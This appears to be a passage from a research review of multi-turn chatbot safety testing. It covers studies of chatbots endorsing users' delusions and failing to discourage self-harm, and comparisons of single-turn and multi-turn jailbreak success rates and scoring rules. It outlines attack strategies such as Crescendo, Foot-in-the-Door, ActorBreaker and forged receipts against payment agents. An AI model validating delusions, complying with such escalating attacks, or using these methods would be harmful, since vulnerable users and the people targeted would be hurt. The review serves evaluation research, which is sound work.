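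The press calls the most serious cases "AI psychosis". *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026), an article on whether this should count as a distinct condition, cautions that nobody has yet established a causal link between chatbots and psychosis. Tests of chatbots can't establish one, because they measure what the model writes, not what happens to the user.

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) uses 589 passages from the chat histories of 18 people who reported delusions and psychological harm. Most passages are about 20 messages long. The tested model receives the transcript up to one of the user's messages and writes the next reply. Another model judges whether the reply shows a given behavior, such as endorsing a delusion, declaring romantic feelings or discouraging self-harm. The test then returns to the original transcript for the next message, so the tested model never continues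 from its own reply.

The researchers added earlier messages from the same conversations to measure the effect of a longer history. With 350 more messages, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm when a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. The added messages came from troubled conversations, often with a chatbot that was already encouraging the user, so that precedent, rather than the length of the history, could explain some of the rise.

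Moore and colleagues therefore adjusted for how often the chatbot's earlier replies had shown the same kind of behavior. Each additional 100 messages was still associated with about 4 points more delusional behavior, 6 points more relationship behavior such as expressing affection, and 4 points less discouragement of harm. They found no clear effect on flattery or on actively helping with harm. So the chatbot's earlier replies can't explain the whole effect, but the user's messages might explain much of the rest.

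Every model in the test showed less delusional, flattering and relationship behavior than the chatbots in the original transcripts, and less active help with harm. But Qwen3.5-9B discouraged harm in only 5.0% of its replies, compared with 25.0% in the originals. The improvements are also weaker evidence of progress than they look, because the researchers chose passages in which the original chatbot behaved badly, so almost any second attempt would look better. Even GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies, showed delusional behavior in 50.3% of its new replies, compared with 86.2% in the originals. The original conversations may also have involved stored memories and standing instructions that the test leaves out. It is fairer to compare GPT-4o's 50.3% with the 15.6% for GPT-5.4's new replies. The judge matched human labels only 77.9% of the time in earlier work, and 18 people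 can't represent all users.

With a fixed script, researchers can study timing more closely. For *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 messages from an isolated, sleep-deprived user who gradually moves from odd experiences to psychotic ideas, some about the AI itself. They sent one message a day to each of 15 models in late 2025. Four trained psychology students rated every reply on several criteria, including whether it treated the user's experiences as possible symptoms.

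Three Claude 4.5 models raised the possibility of illness between day 3 and day 6. Two versions of GPT-5.1 did so on days 7 and 14, and six other models did so only from day 21 onwards. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and two Gemini 2.5 models never did, and instead offered more emotional support as the user got worse.

Recognizing the problem did not always lead to protective advice. The Claude 4.5 models told the user to take a break from the chatbot on 23 to 28 of the 30 days, while the GPT-5.1 models never did, even once they were consistently treating the messages as symptoms. Sterna and colleagues also think Claude Haiku 4.5, the fastest model to treat the user as ill, did so too early.

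Claude Opus 3 and DeepSeek-V3 each mentioned professional help once, on day 3. A test that ended that day would have credited both models for it and missed that neither mentioned it again in the next 27 days. The study has only one conversation per model, so it can't show how much a model's timing would vary if the researchers repeated the script. The messages also became more alarming each day, so changes in the replies could be due to the content of the messages, the longer conversation history, or both.

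Unlike a script, a simulated user can react to the model. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play 30 kinds of user. Each combined one of five vulnerabilities, such as depression or mania, with one of six aims, such as seeking reassurance or relying on the chatbot emotionally. Each kind of user talked to each of nine chatbots three times, for a total of 810 conversations of up to ten turns. A judge model scored each reply from 1 to 10 for concerning behavior. Its scores correlated with clinicians' ratings at 0.49, slightly higher than the correlation between the clinicians' own ratings (0.41).

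The chatbot's concerning behavior increased over the conversation. It rose fastest with simulated users who had mania or psychosis, and earlier and more sharply when users sought dependence on the chatbot or wanted it to glorify their experiences. Conversations ended early if the simulated user judged that the chatbot had failed badly enough. These early endings can't explain the rise, because they should have left safer conversations in the later turns and lowered the average score. In one group of conversations, however, the scores rose and then fell.

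Weilnhammer and colleagues instructed Claude to play vulnerable users and stay in character while trying to make the chatbot fail, so part of the rise may come from a user who pushed harder each time. Simulated healthy users with the same six aims drew significantly less of the concerning behavior. This suggests that vulnerability mattered too, but it does not show how often real vulnerable users would get such replies.

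*AI Psychosis* (2026) measured the user's side of the conversation instead. Its simulated users imitated people's Reddit posting histories. When those people had already written about delusion-related subjects, the simulated users' delusion-related language increased as the conversation went on. It increased much less when the chatbot received a running score of this language and adjusted its replies. The result is promising for detection during a conversation, but a language model wrote the user's words here too, and it may be easier to steer than a person with a delusion.

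Ordinary emotional conversation may also change how a model behaves, even when the user has no delusions. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) used a direction in models' internal representations to measure how closely they keep to their usual assistant persona, and related this measure to the user's preceding message, using 15,000 messages for each model. Bounded tasks and technical questions kept models in the persona, while messages that disclosed emotional vulnerability or pressed the model to reflect on its own nature moved them away from it. Both of these kinds of message are common in the transcripts of people who came to harm, and a filter that checks one message at a time would not flag either as an attack.

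## What side-by-side comparisons have found

Several teams have attacked the same models with single messages and with conversations, and compared the success rates. Most report that conversations succeed more often, as Song and colleagues did with their scripted attacks. But hardly any team changed only the number of turns, and the other differences between their tests may be large enough to reverse a result.

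### People with many turns against programs with one

In August 2024, Li, Han and colleagues at Scale AI, which red-teams models commercially, published *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*. Developers of new defenses had mostly tested them with automated attacks that send a single message. Li and colleagues wanted to know how well the same defenses would resist experienced people attacking through a chat window.

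The comparison covered four defenses, all built on Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct. RR is the circuit-breaker method that Bullwinkel and colleagues later attacked with Crescendo, and CYGNET is a closed commercial model that also uses circuit breakers. LAT trains a model to withstand disturbances to its internal representations. DERTA trains a model to refuse even partway through a harmful answer.

The testers worked through 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection, with up to 30 minutes for each. If an attempt only partly succeeded, a second person tried from scratch, and if a reviewer rejected a claimed success, a third person tried. The researchers then used GPT-4o to check the successes that reviewers had approved, and this check rejected 6% to 12% of them, depending on the defense. The researchers also ran six published automated attacks on the three open defenses. Two of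 these attacks used the model's internal workings, which the human testers could not see. The table shows the share of the 240 requests on which each kind of attacker succeeded.

| Defense | People, many turns | Best single program, one turn | Any of the six programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 5.4% | 8.3% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 35.0% | 68.3% |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

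Li and colleagues summarize this as human success rates above 70% against defenses that report single-digit rates under automated single-turn attacks. Only LAT clearly fits that summary. Human attackers succeeded against RR about half the time, and automated attacks succeeded against DERTA at rates far above single digits. The 0% automated success rates for CYGNET come from its developers' paper, and Li and colleagues warn against comparing them directly with the human rate because the model may have had different standing instructions.

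The more serious problem is that the study compared people holding conversations with programs sending single messages. The people also had more freedom to keep trying, since they could send any number of messages within the half hour. To separate these effects, the researchers would have needed two more groups, one of people limited to one message and one of programs allowed to converse. They suggest both as future work.

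Of the successful human attacks on HarmBench requests, 91.62% took more than one turn. Some of these attacks might also have worked in one turn, because testers who can continue have little reason to perfect an opening message.

Bullwinkel and colleagues' experiment comes close to supplying one of the missing groups. Their automated Crescendo attacks succeeded in 54.2% of attempts against circuit breakers on the same Llama model, about as often as Scale AI's human attackers did. Human skill was therefore probably not essential to beating that defense. The comparison is rough, because the goals and judges differed and the 54.2% is a share of attempts rather than of goals.

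Li and colleagues also tested a model from which developers had tried to remove hazardous biological knowledge. Human testers recovered answers to 51.2% of 43 questions, compared with 25.6% for the six programs combined. The testers had no time limit and spent 240 hours in total, more than five hours per question, so the gap again reflects their effort as well as the use of multiple turns.

*Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (September 2024) compares the same content in both formats. It reports average success rates of 21.0% for single messages and 24.1% for conversations, so most of the gap between the formats disappeared when the content was held fixed.

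The two formats still caught different failures. Of the successful attacks on Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% worked only as a conversation and 8.3% only as a single message. Of those on GPT-3.5, a third worked only as a single message and none only as a conversation. The Claude percentages could come from as few as 12 successful attacks. A model's replies also vary from one try to the next, so sending the same message twice would probably produce some of this disagreement.

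### Cisco's tests of 15 closed models

Conley and Chang (2026) made a much larger comparison for the technology company Cisco, published in May as *Proprietary Problems*. They tested 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Each model received 2,006 single prompts, or 30,090 in total. The multi-turn test included 6,986 attacks in 1,456 conversations, an average of about 466 attacks and 97 conversations per model. The attacker could adapt to the model's replies during these conversations, using strategies such as role-play, gradual escalation and rewording a refused request.

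The table shows ten of the models. The single-turn figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from SiliconANGLE's *Cisco report finds no closed frontier AI model is safe* (2026). The single-turn figures for Nova Lite and Nova Micro are calculated from their multi-turn rates and the drops that Conley and Chang report.

| Model | Single-turn success | Multi-turn success | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
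| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% | +19.49 |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% | −34.06 |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | −34.74 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% | +18.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.20% | +12.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +8.97 |
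| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 |

The other five models, three from Anthropic and two from OpenAI, had multi-turn rates between 12.18% and 13.53%.

Conley and Chang describe GPT-5.4's result as a ninefold increase under multi-turn pressure. The table supports their conclusion that a low single-turn rate does not guarantee safety in conversation. It is much less clear that the conversations caused the increase, given the results for the three Amazon models.

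### What the falling rates imply

Amazon's Nova models failed far less often in Cisco's multi-turn test than in the single-turn test. Extra turns can't lower the failure rate if testers continue the same opening messages and count any harmful reply as a failure, so the two tests must have used different prompts, counted failures differently, or both.

The single prompts probably differed a good deal from those used in the conversations. Cisco's researchers chose the prompts partly for their high success rates, and the two sets seem to have emphasized different subjects. Among the single prompts, hate speech (27.53%), profanity (26.46%) and specialized advice (23.18%) had the highest success rates. In the conversations, murder had the highest rate (61.33%), and attempts to get a model to reveal its hidden instructions also had a high one. A model that swears on request but is careful about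 violence could do badly on the single prompts and well in the conversations. Conley and Chang treat the Nova models' results as evidence of unusual resilience in conversation, but they do not say whether those models fit this description.

How the study counts successes may matter even more. Its single-turn rates are the share of prompts that succeeded, while its multi-turn rates are the share of "attacks" that succeeded, with an average of 4.8 attacks per conversation. Conley and Chang describe an attack as an interactive attempt, but they also say that the success labels apply to individual exchanges between attacker and model, so it is unclear exactly what they counted.

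Nova Lite shows how much this could change. Of the attacks on it, 28.87% succeeded. If those successes all fell in the same conversations, about 29% of conversations would contain one. If they were independent of each other, the share would be

1 − (1 − 0.2887)^4.8 ≈ 80%

Nova Lite's single-turn rate of 63.61% lies between the two. Nova 2 Lite's single-turn rate was 34.05%, and the share of its conversations with at least one success could be anywhere from 8% to 38%, depending on how the successes were spread among them. All three falls could therefore become rises if Cisco counted conversations instead of attacks.

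Some of the fall could also be real, if a model becomes more likely to recognize an attack as it goes on. *MultiTurnPSB* (2026), a test of medical safety, scores each turn separately. On the first turn, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave unsafe replies at similar rates, 34.8% and 31.8%. By the fourth, GPT-4.1-mini's rate had risen to 78.8% and Claude's had fallen to 4.1%. Claude explicitly pointed out the manipulation in 0.9% of its first replies and 38.8% of its fourth. The later figures need some caution because one of the models writing the attacks, also a Claude Sonnet, increasingly refused to write them.

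If different prompts and counting can contribute to a 35-point fall among the Nova models, they can also affect the other results in the table, including the 22-point rise. The figures for GPT-5.4 come from two separate tests, so they don't show how much more often the model would have failed if Cisco had continued its single-turn prompts over more turns.

Comparisons between models on the same test avoid this problem. When Grok 4.1 Fast was set to reason through a problem before answering, the rate fell from 88.30% to 43.47% in the multi-turn test and from 34.15% to 23.98% in the single-turn test. The model did better with reasoning on in both tests, but the single-turn test alone would have suggested a much smaller benefit.

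### How far to trust Cisco's numbers

Conley and Chang state many of the study's limits. They say the success rates do not estimate how often such failures happen in real use, because the prompts were deliberately difficult. They tested the models without the standing instructions and filters that a finished product might have. They also used the existing success labels without rechecking them or reporting how often the people or programs that assigned them agreed.

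The results for individual subjects are based on few attacks. Most combinations of model and category had only five, so a single success changes the rate by 20 percentage points. Even with all 15 models combined, each of the main categories has just 75 attacks. Conley and Chang recommend using these figures to decide what to test next rather than to compare models.

The overall rates are more reliable, but perhaps less so than their published margins suggest. Conley and Chang use the standard approximation for a 95% margin of error:

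1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the success rate and n the number of trials. For GPT-5.4, with about 466 attacks, this gives a margin of 3.9 points. The formula assumes that the attacks are independent. If attacks in the same conversation tend to succeed or fail together, the number of independent trials may be closer to 97, and the margin would be about 8.6 points. The eight models with multi-turn rates between 7.89% and 16.20% would then be hard to tell apart.

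Cisco sells a security product, AI Defense, and says the findings are meant to inform products like it. It concludes that companies need protection outside the model because no model it tested is safe in conversation. That may be good advice, but Cisco profits if customers follow it, and reporting a ninefold increase promotes the product better than reporting two tests that used different prompts.

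Conley and Chang recommend a manual review of any model whose single-turn and multi-turn rates differ by more than 15 points, a rule that flags eight of the 15 models. But the size of the difference depends on how hard Cisco made each set of prompts, so the same rule would flag different models if the single prompts were easier or the conversations tougher.

### The earlier study of open-weight models

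An earlier Cisco paper, *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, November 2025), made a similar comparison using eight open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The average attack success rate was 13.11% for single prompts and 64.21% for conversations. Every model had a higher rate in conversation, and Mistral Large-2 had the highest, at 92.78%. Chang and colleagues describe the increase as twofold to tenfold, but their figures for individual models give 1.7 to 8.5 times.

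The two tests again used different methods. For the single-turn test, the researchers drew 1,024 prompts at random from Cisco's private database. For the multi-turn test, they pursued 96 chosen goals with five strategies, usually over five to ten turns. GPT-3.5 Turbo, by then an old model, wrote the attacks and judged whether they had worked. If it misunderstood a goal, the error could affect both the attack and the verdict, although Chang and colleagues present this dual role as a source of objectivity. The number of conversations is also unclear. They report 499 across all models, or about 62 each, but trying all five strategies on all 96 goals would require 480 per model.

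Google's Gemma-3-1B had the smallest gap between attack success rates, which were 15.33% for single prompts and 25.86% for conversations. Chang and colleagues think this may reflect Google's emphasis on safety. Gemma-3-1B is also very small, so it may have been less able to follow a long attack through to a useful harmful answer. But Amazon's researchers had found earlier that year that small models are not always harder to attack in conversation.

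### Tests that share their opening messages

*Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs* (Singhania, Dupuy and colleagues at Amazon, 2025) came closer to changing only the number of turns. Its method, MM-ART, scores each conversation after the first turn and after every later one. The study used 1,485 opening messages, some written by people and the rest written by language models or taken from a public collection. Another language model wrote four further messages for each conversation, adapting them to the target's replies, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the results.

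For the four larger models tested, the share of English conversations with an unsafe reply rose from 21% after one turn to 36% after five. A conversation counted as a failure if any reply was unsafe, which, as *SEMA-Auto* (2026) points out, gives one attack several chances to succeed. The increase slowed in later turns. The second turn raised the rate by a relative 30% to 40%, depending on the language, and the fifth by 5% to 7%.

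Changing the language had about as much effect as adding four turns. When the researchers machine-translated the opening messages from English into Japanese, the first-turn rate rose from 21% to 34%. After five turns in Japanese, it reached 62%. A team that can afford only one improvement to an English single-turn test might therefore gain as much from translating it as from adding turns, at least with these models.

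The first reply was a refusal in 29% of conversations, and only 6.64% of those conversations had produced an unsafe reply by the fifth turn. The rate across all conversations was 54.7%, which implies about 74% for those that did not begin with a refusal. Singhania and colleagues suggest that an early refusal makes later unsafe replies less likely because it stays in the conversation. The requests a model refuses immediately may also be the ones it is least likely to answer however they are phrased.

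Scale AI's testers had reported a similar problem with the RR defense. One gibberish reply spoiled the rest of the conversation, so they had to restart or return to an earlier point. Conversations with LAT rarely recovered either, but testers could often get DERTA to comply after it had refused. An attacker who can start again loses little from an early refusal, but MM-ART's attacker had to continue the same conversation.

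The choice of judge affected the success rates far more than the number of turns did. When Singhania and colleagues replaced Claude with Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety classifier, the rates were four to five times lower. They read a sample of the results and concluded that Llama Guard was missing many unsafe replies.

Human judging led to a different conclusion in another study, published in March 2026. Mehrabi, Albiero and colleagues (2026) at Meta built *FERRET*, an automated attacker that learns from its earlier attempts which opening messages work, then continues each conversation to three turns, sometimes using images as well as text. The researchers also ran it with a limit of one turn, for a fair comparison with FLIRT, an earlier attacker that sends only single messages. The target was Meta's Llama Maverick.

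| Judge | One turn | Three turns |
|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard | 13.7% | 21.7% |
| People | 6% of 250 | 27.4% of 1,000 |

Mehrabi and colleagues say that the human results align with the automated ones. Both show a higher success rate in conversation than in single messages, but the rate rises by a factor of 1.6 according to LlamaGuard and 4.6 according to people. This difference affects whether conversation looks better than sending three separate messages. Three messages would succeed at least once about 36% of the time at LlamaGuard's single-turn rate, which is more often than conversation does by LlamaGuard's judgment. At the human single-turn rate they would succeed about 17% of the time, which is less often than conversation does by people's judgment.

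The single-turn test found 15 failures in 250 examples, or 6%. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 10%, still far below 27.4%, so the small sample can't explain the difference. The labeling is a bigger source of uncertainty. The labelers were trained in the safety policies, but only one person judged each conversation, so there is no way to know how often a second would have agreed.

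Changing how FERRET chose its opening messages raised its success rate more than adding turns did. In the main experiment, it learned from a random mixture of past successes and failures. When the researchers gave it only the successes, its three-turn success rate, as judged by LlamaGuard, rose 11.3 points, from 21.7% to 33.0%. Going from one turn to three added 8 points.

An average gain can also come almost entirely from a single kind of attack. *APort Vault* (2026) replayed attacks in single-turn and multi-turn form against AI agents that can make payments. Attacks that used forged receipts caused 1 unauthorized transfer in 2,184 single-turn attempts and 112 in 2,183 multi-turn attempts. Five other kinds of attack together caused 9 in single-turn form and 18 in multi-turn form, with more than 30,000 attempts in each. Almost all of the increase came from forged receipts, so the total alone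 would overstate how much more dangerous conversation made attacks in general.

### Different tests, different rankings

These studies differ on how much conversation increases attack success, but most found that models rank differently in single-turn and multi-turn tests. In Cisco's study of 15 closed models, Nova 2 Lite had the lowest attack success rate in conversation but the fourth highest on single prompts. Among the open-weight models, Gemma ranked fifth safest on single prompts and safest in conversation.

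A rank correlation measures how similar two rankings are, and is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation between models' single-turn and multi-turn rankings, calculated from Cisco's published rates, is about 0.62 for the eight open-weight models and 0.47 for the ten closed models in the table above. The five closed models missing from the table would probably raise the second figure, since at least three of them did well on both tests. *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026), which tests models on risks to teenagers in China, gives a correlation of 0.73. In that paper, GLM-4-32B ranked sixth on single messages and first in conversation, while DeepSeek-V2-Lite went from third to eighth.

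A buyer who chose a model by its single-turn score could therefore pick the wrong one for a chat service. But some of the disagreement between single-turn and multi-turn rankings may come from differences in the prompts rather than from conversation, since two single-turn tests with different prompts would not produce identical rankings either. None of these studies measured how much the rankings from two such tests would differ.

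MM-ART provides a partial check because its one-turn and five-turn rates come from the same conversations. The table shows averages over seven languages. The last column is calculated from the other two and covers only conversations in which the first reply was safe.

| Model | Unsafe by turn 1 | Unsafe by turn 5 | Went wrong later after a safe first reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 19.0% | 40.6% | 26.7% |
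| Llama 3.1-70B | 25.2% | 46.2% | 28.1% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 25.2% | 48.2% | 30.7% |
| Command R+ | 35.1% | 53.0% | 27.6% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 35.7% | 64.8% | 45.3% |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 42.4% | 75.4% | 57.3% |

With the same openings and the same judge, the models ranked in the same order after one turn and after five, apart from a tie at turn one, partly because the five-turn rate includes every first-turn failure. The last column excludes those failures, and its order is different. Command R+ and Llama 3.2-3B failed at almost the same rate on the first message, 35.1% and 35.7%. After a safe first reply, Command R+ failed in 27.6% of conversations and Llama 3.2-3B in 45.3%, a difference that a test of the opening messages alone would have missed.

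## How scoring rules and budgets change the number of harms found

A single-turn test produces one reply to judge, but a ten-turn conversation produces ten, and testers have to combine the ten verdicts into one result. Any-turn scoring counts a conversation as a failure if any reply is harmful, while final-turn scoring counts only the last reply. Testers also decide how long the attacker may keep trying. These choices can change the success rate more than the choice of attack does.

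### What the judge reads

A judge can read either one reply or the whole conversation. Zhang and colleagues write its verdict at turn t as

e_t = E(r_t, x) or e_t = E(H_t, x)

where E is the judge, x is the harmful goal, r_t is the latest reply, and H_t is the conversation up to and including that reply. In the library example, the fourth reply might be nothing more than a character's name. A judge who had only that reply and the goal would need to know the novel to recognize a spoiler. With the whole conversation, the judge could work it out, because the assistant had just revealed that one alibi fails.

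The verdict may be a yes or no, or a score, such as harmfulness from 1 to 5. With a score, evaluators also have to choose the point at which a reply counts as a successful attack.

### False alarms add up over a conversation

The formula for at least one success in several tries applies to a judge's mistakes too. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless replies, and its errors are independent. The chance that it flags at least one reply in a harmless ten-turn conversation is

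1 − (1 − 0.02)^10 ≈ 18%

The same judge would flag 2% of harmless single-turn tests. A model that never gave a harmful reply would therefore appear to fail nine times as often in multi-turn tests as in single-turn ones.

If 5% of the conversations contain harm and the judge catches all of them, it will flag about 22% of conversations in total, and more than three-quarters of those flags will be false. To keep false alarms down to 2% of ten-turn conversations, the judge could wrongly flag only about 0.2% of harmless replies.

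A judge's errors are unlikely to be independent. A judge that mistakes talk of a fictional murder for a threat will probably do so throughout a conversation about a detective novel. It would wrongly flag anywhere from 2% of conversations, if all its errors fell in the same few, to 20%, if no two errors fell in the same one. The error rate may also change from turn to turn, since the later replies in an escalating attack are closer to the harmful subject and probably harder to classify.

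Any-turn scoring reduces the chance of missing a harmful conversation. If a judge misses 20% of harmful replies and its errors are independent, it will miss all three harmful replies in a conversation less than 1% of the time. The rule therefore suits a judge that screens conversations for human reviewers.

### The case for scoring only the last reply

*SEMA-Auto*, an October 2026 paper from Microsoft and the University of Rochester, argues for final-turn scoring. It introduces an attacker model that reads the target's replies and decides when the target has complied and the conversation can end. Most other attacks either follow a fixed-length plan or use a separate judge after every reply.

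Any-turn scoring gives an attack a chance to succeed at every turn, so with no limit on turns, an attacker could continue until some reply succeeded by luck. With a limit of N turns, the any-turn rate should be compared with the rate for N separate single messages, since both give the attacker N chances. Final-turn scoring gives every attack one chance, however long the conversation, and it requires the attacker to detect when it has succeeded. *SEMA-Auto* argues that an attacker that gets a harmful reply without detecting it has measured the target only by chance.

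The choice of rule greatly affects the results. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B on the 159 standard requests in HarmBench, and both columns use the same classifier as judge. GOAT is an attack that picks from a list of conversational strategies, and SEMA is an earlier attack by several of the same researchers that follows a fixed seven-turn plan.

| Attack | Last reply harmful | Any of the first ten replies harmful |
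|---|---|---|
| SEMA-Auto | 77.4% | 88.1% |
| SEMA | 73.0% | 92.5% |
| X-Teaming | 50.3% | 62.6% |
| Crescendo | 48.4% | 56.6% |
| GOAT | 5.0% | 66.7% |

GOAT has no judge to end a conversation early, so it always uses all ten turns. Of the eleven multi-turn attacks tested on this model, it ranked last under final-turn scoring, at 5%, and fourth under any-turn scoring, at 66.7%. If the classifier had flagged 5% of replies at every turn, at most 50% of conversations could have contained a flagged reply. The classifier therefore flagged earlier replies more often, on average, than final ones.

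Final-turn scoring misses harmful replies from earlier in the conversation. *SEMA-Auto* acknowledges that a later refusal can't take back a reply the model has already given, so it reports any-turn rates separately.

The researchers also measured how often attacks lost a success in this way, by counting how many conversations with at least one harmful reply ended with a reply that was not harmful. Depending on the judge and the collection of requests, SEMA lost 10.9% to 30.8% of its successes, and Foot-in-the-Door, another attack without a judge, lost 26.5% to 37.5%. SEMA-Auto's attacker lost 3.7% to 13.4%.

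Final-turn scoring favors an attacker designed to know when to stop. On AdvBench, a collection of 520 harmful requests, SEMA-Auto's attacker led SEMA by 82.6% to 74.5% under final-turn scoring, averaged over five target models. Under any-turn scoring, SEMA led by 88.6% to 87.0%, but it had seven replies scored in every conversation, while SEMA-Auto's attacker had an average of 2.7. When the researchers counted only the first three turns of both, SEMA-Auto's attacker led again, by 85.1% to 82.2%. This supports the complaint that any-turn scoring rewards long conversations.

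Even a limit on the number of turns can more than halve an attack's measured success rate. Jigsaw Puzzle, an attack that splits a request into pieces and asks the model to put them together at the end, succeeded on 61.6% of HarmBench requests against GPT-4.1-mini by its last reply, but on only 28.9% within the first ten turns. Its conversations averaged 10.9 turns, so a ten-turn limit often cut off the final step, when the model puts the pieces together.

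Final-turn scoring is reasonable for comparing attacks that aim at a single goal. It is a poor way to count the harmful replies that users will read, especially when there is no attacker and no planned final request. For example, it would miss a chatbot encouraging a delusion if the chatbot recommended a doctor in its last reply. An any-turn rate, reported with the number of turns and the judge's false-alarm rate, is more useful to a developer.

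### When the attack stops on the judge's verdict

An attack can have several chances to succeed even when only the last reply is scored. Many attacks consult a judge after every reply and stop as soon as it reports success. If the same judge then scores the last reply, the result is the same as any-turn scoring. If that judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless replies, 18% of harmless conversations will be recorded as successes within ten turns.

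Scoring the replies again can show how often this happens. *SEMA-Auto* took conversations that Crescendo had ended as successes and sent the same replies to the same judge, GPT-4o, with the same instructions. Crescendo's judge scores replies from 0 to 100, and 80 or more counts as a success. Only 82.8% of the replies reached 80 the second time, and 71.0% of the rest scored 0. About one in eight supposed successes therefore fell to 0 with no change in the reply. For X-Teaming, which uses a different scoring prompt, 92.0% of the successes were scored as successes again.

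These figures show that some successes depended on when the attack happened to stop, but not which of the two verdicts was right. The researchers checked only replies that the judge had accepted, so the figures can't show how often it would have accepted a reply it first rejected.

If a different judge scores the final result, an attack can't benefit from random errors in the judge it uses to decide when to stop. But the two judges may have different standards. TRACE and TROJail, two attacks trained by reinforcement learning, stop when HarmBench's classifier reports success. GPT-4o-mini, using written instructions, gave the same verdict in only 61.6% of TRACE's cases and 51.6% of TROJail's. An attack that stops early because its judge is lenient might have met the stricter standard if it had continued.

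The measured success rate of the same attack on the same model can vary widely with the judge. Crescendo's success rate against GPT-4o on AdvBench was 28.3% with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, 44.2% with HarmBench's classifier and 88.8% with Qwen3 Guard, a safety filter from Alibaba. The first two test whether a reply clearly fulfills the harmful request, while Qwen3 Guard tests whether it is unsafe, which is an easier standard to meet.

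### Five attacks with the same limits

In *MT-JailBench* (May 2026), Zhang and colleagues measured the effects of the budget and the judge separately. They rebuilt five multi-turn attacks from interchangeable parts and ran each against GPT-4o, GPT-5 and two Llama 3 models on 159 harmful behaviors from HarmBench. The success rate is the share of behaviors for which a reply from the target model met the harmful goal.

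Crescendo and X-Teaming write each message in response to the conversation so far. X-Teaming divides the work between several models and can restart with a new strategy. Chain of Attack, Foot-in-the-Door and ActorBreaker write their messages in advance and revise them if something goes wrong. Chain of Attack checks whether each reply has moved closer in meaning to the goal, and goes back if it has not. Foot-in-the-Door raises its requests in small steps. ActorBreaker approaches the goal through people or things connected with it, and can switch to another if the first fails.

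Under the abundant budget, each attack kept its published settings, with up to 50 exchanges with the target. Under the limited budget, every attack had at most ten exchanges and three retries per turn, and could not restart after failing. Zhang and colleagues also had three judges score the results. The two from Chain of Attack and Foot-in-the-Door gave yes-or-no verdicts, and the one from ActorBreaker and X-Teaming used a five-point scale.

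The table shows success rates against GPT-4o. "Own judge" is the judge the attack normally uses, and "all judges" means all three had to agree.

| Attack | Abundant budget, own judge | Limited budget, own judge | Abundant budget, all judges | Limited budget, all judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 80.5% | 49.1% | 44.7% |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% | 71.7% | 72.6% | 59.8% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 86.8% | 79.3% | 17.6% | 17.6% |
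| Crescendo | 74.2% | 79.3% | 64.8% | 67.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 30.8% | 43.4% | 19.5% |

Crescendo ranked fourth under the original settings but first under the limited budget with all three judges. ActorBreaker lost more than half its successes when it could no longer switch to a new starting point after a failure. Foot-in-the-Door lost little from the smaller budget but dropped 69.2 points under the stricter judging.

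The changes on GPT-5 were similar. Under the limited budget, X-Teaming's success rate fell from 56.6% to 31.8%, and Chain of Attack's fell from 81.1% to 45.9%. When all three judges were also used, X-Teaming was the most successful attack, at 25.2%, and Chain of Attack fell to 11.3%. Judging by the original rates alone, Chain of Attack would have seemed much more dangerous than X-Teaming.

Foot-in-the-Door's judge seems to score that attack more leniently than others. For most attacks, its success rates were similar to those from the Chain of Attack judge, but on Foot-in-the-Door's conversations the Chain of Attack judge counted less than half as many successes. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a judge built for one attack may overfit to it. Foot-in-the-Door's judge also classifies replies only as safe or unsafe, so it may count an unsafe reply as a success even if the reply does not meet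 the attack's goal.

The strictest figures may be too low. If each judge recognizes 90% of real successes and their errors are independent, all three will recognize only 73% of them. Agreement among three language models also can't replace human labels, because the models may make the same mistakes. And applying a stricter judge to finished conversations may give a different result from running the attack with that judge, because an attack that uses the judge's verdicts to decide when to retry or stop might have used its remaining turns to get a more complete answer.

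Crescendo's success rate against GPT-4o was five percentage points (eight of the 159 behaviors) higher with the limited budget than with the abundant one. Less searching should not help an attack, so the rise probably reflects chance variation between runs or some difference in settings. Other differences of that size in the results deserve little weight.

Some attacks still did much better than others with the same budget and judges. To find out why, Zhang and colleagues replaced the parts of Crescendo one at a time. The way an attack wrote its messages made the most difference, more than its rules for revising them or deciding when to retry. They then combined Crescendo's message writing with X-Teaming's other parts. With a fixed budget and the five-point judge, the combination beat both original attacks on 19 of 21 models. On Grok 4.1 Fast, it reached 81.1%, compared with 49.7% for Crescendo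 and 62.3% for X-Teaming. The two exceptions were Claude models, on which plain Crescendo did better.

The measured gap between two attacks also depends on how many complete runs each gets. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave Crescendo's and X-Teaming's message writers the same rules for revising and retrying, and ran each up to 15 times on the harmful behaviors it had not yet elicited. Crescendo's writer got most of its successes in the first few runs and was clearly ahead after two. X-Teaming's writer, which used a different prepared strategy in each run, improved more gradually and reached about the same success rate by the 15th.

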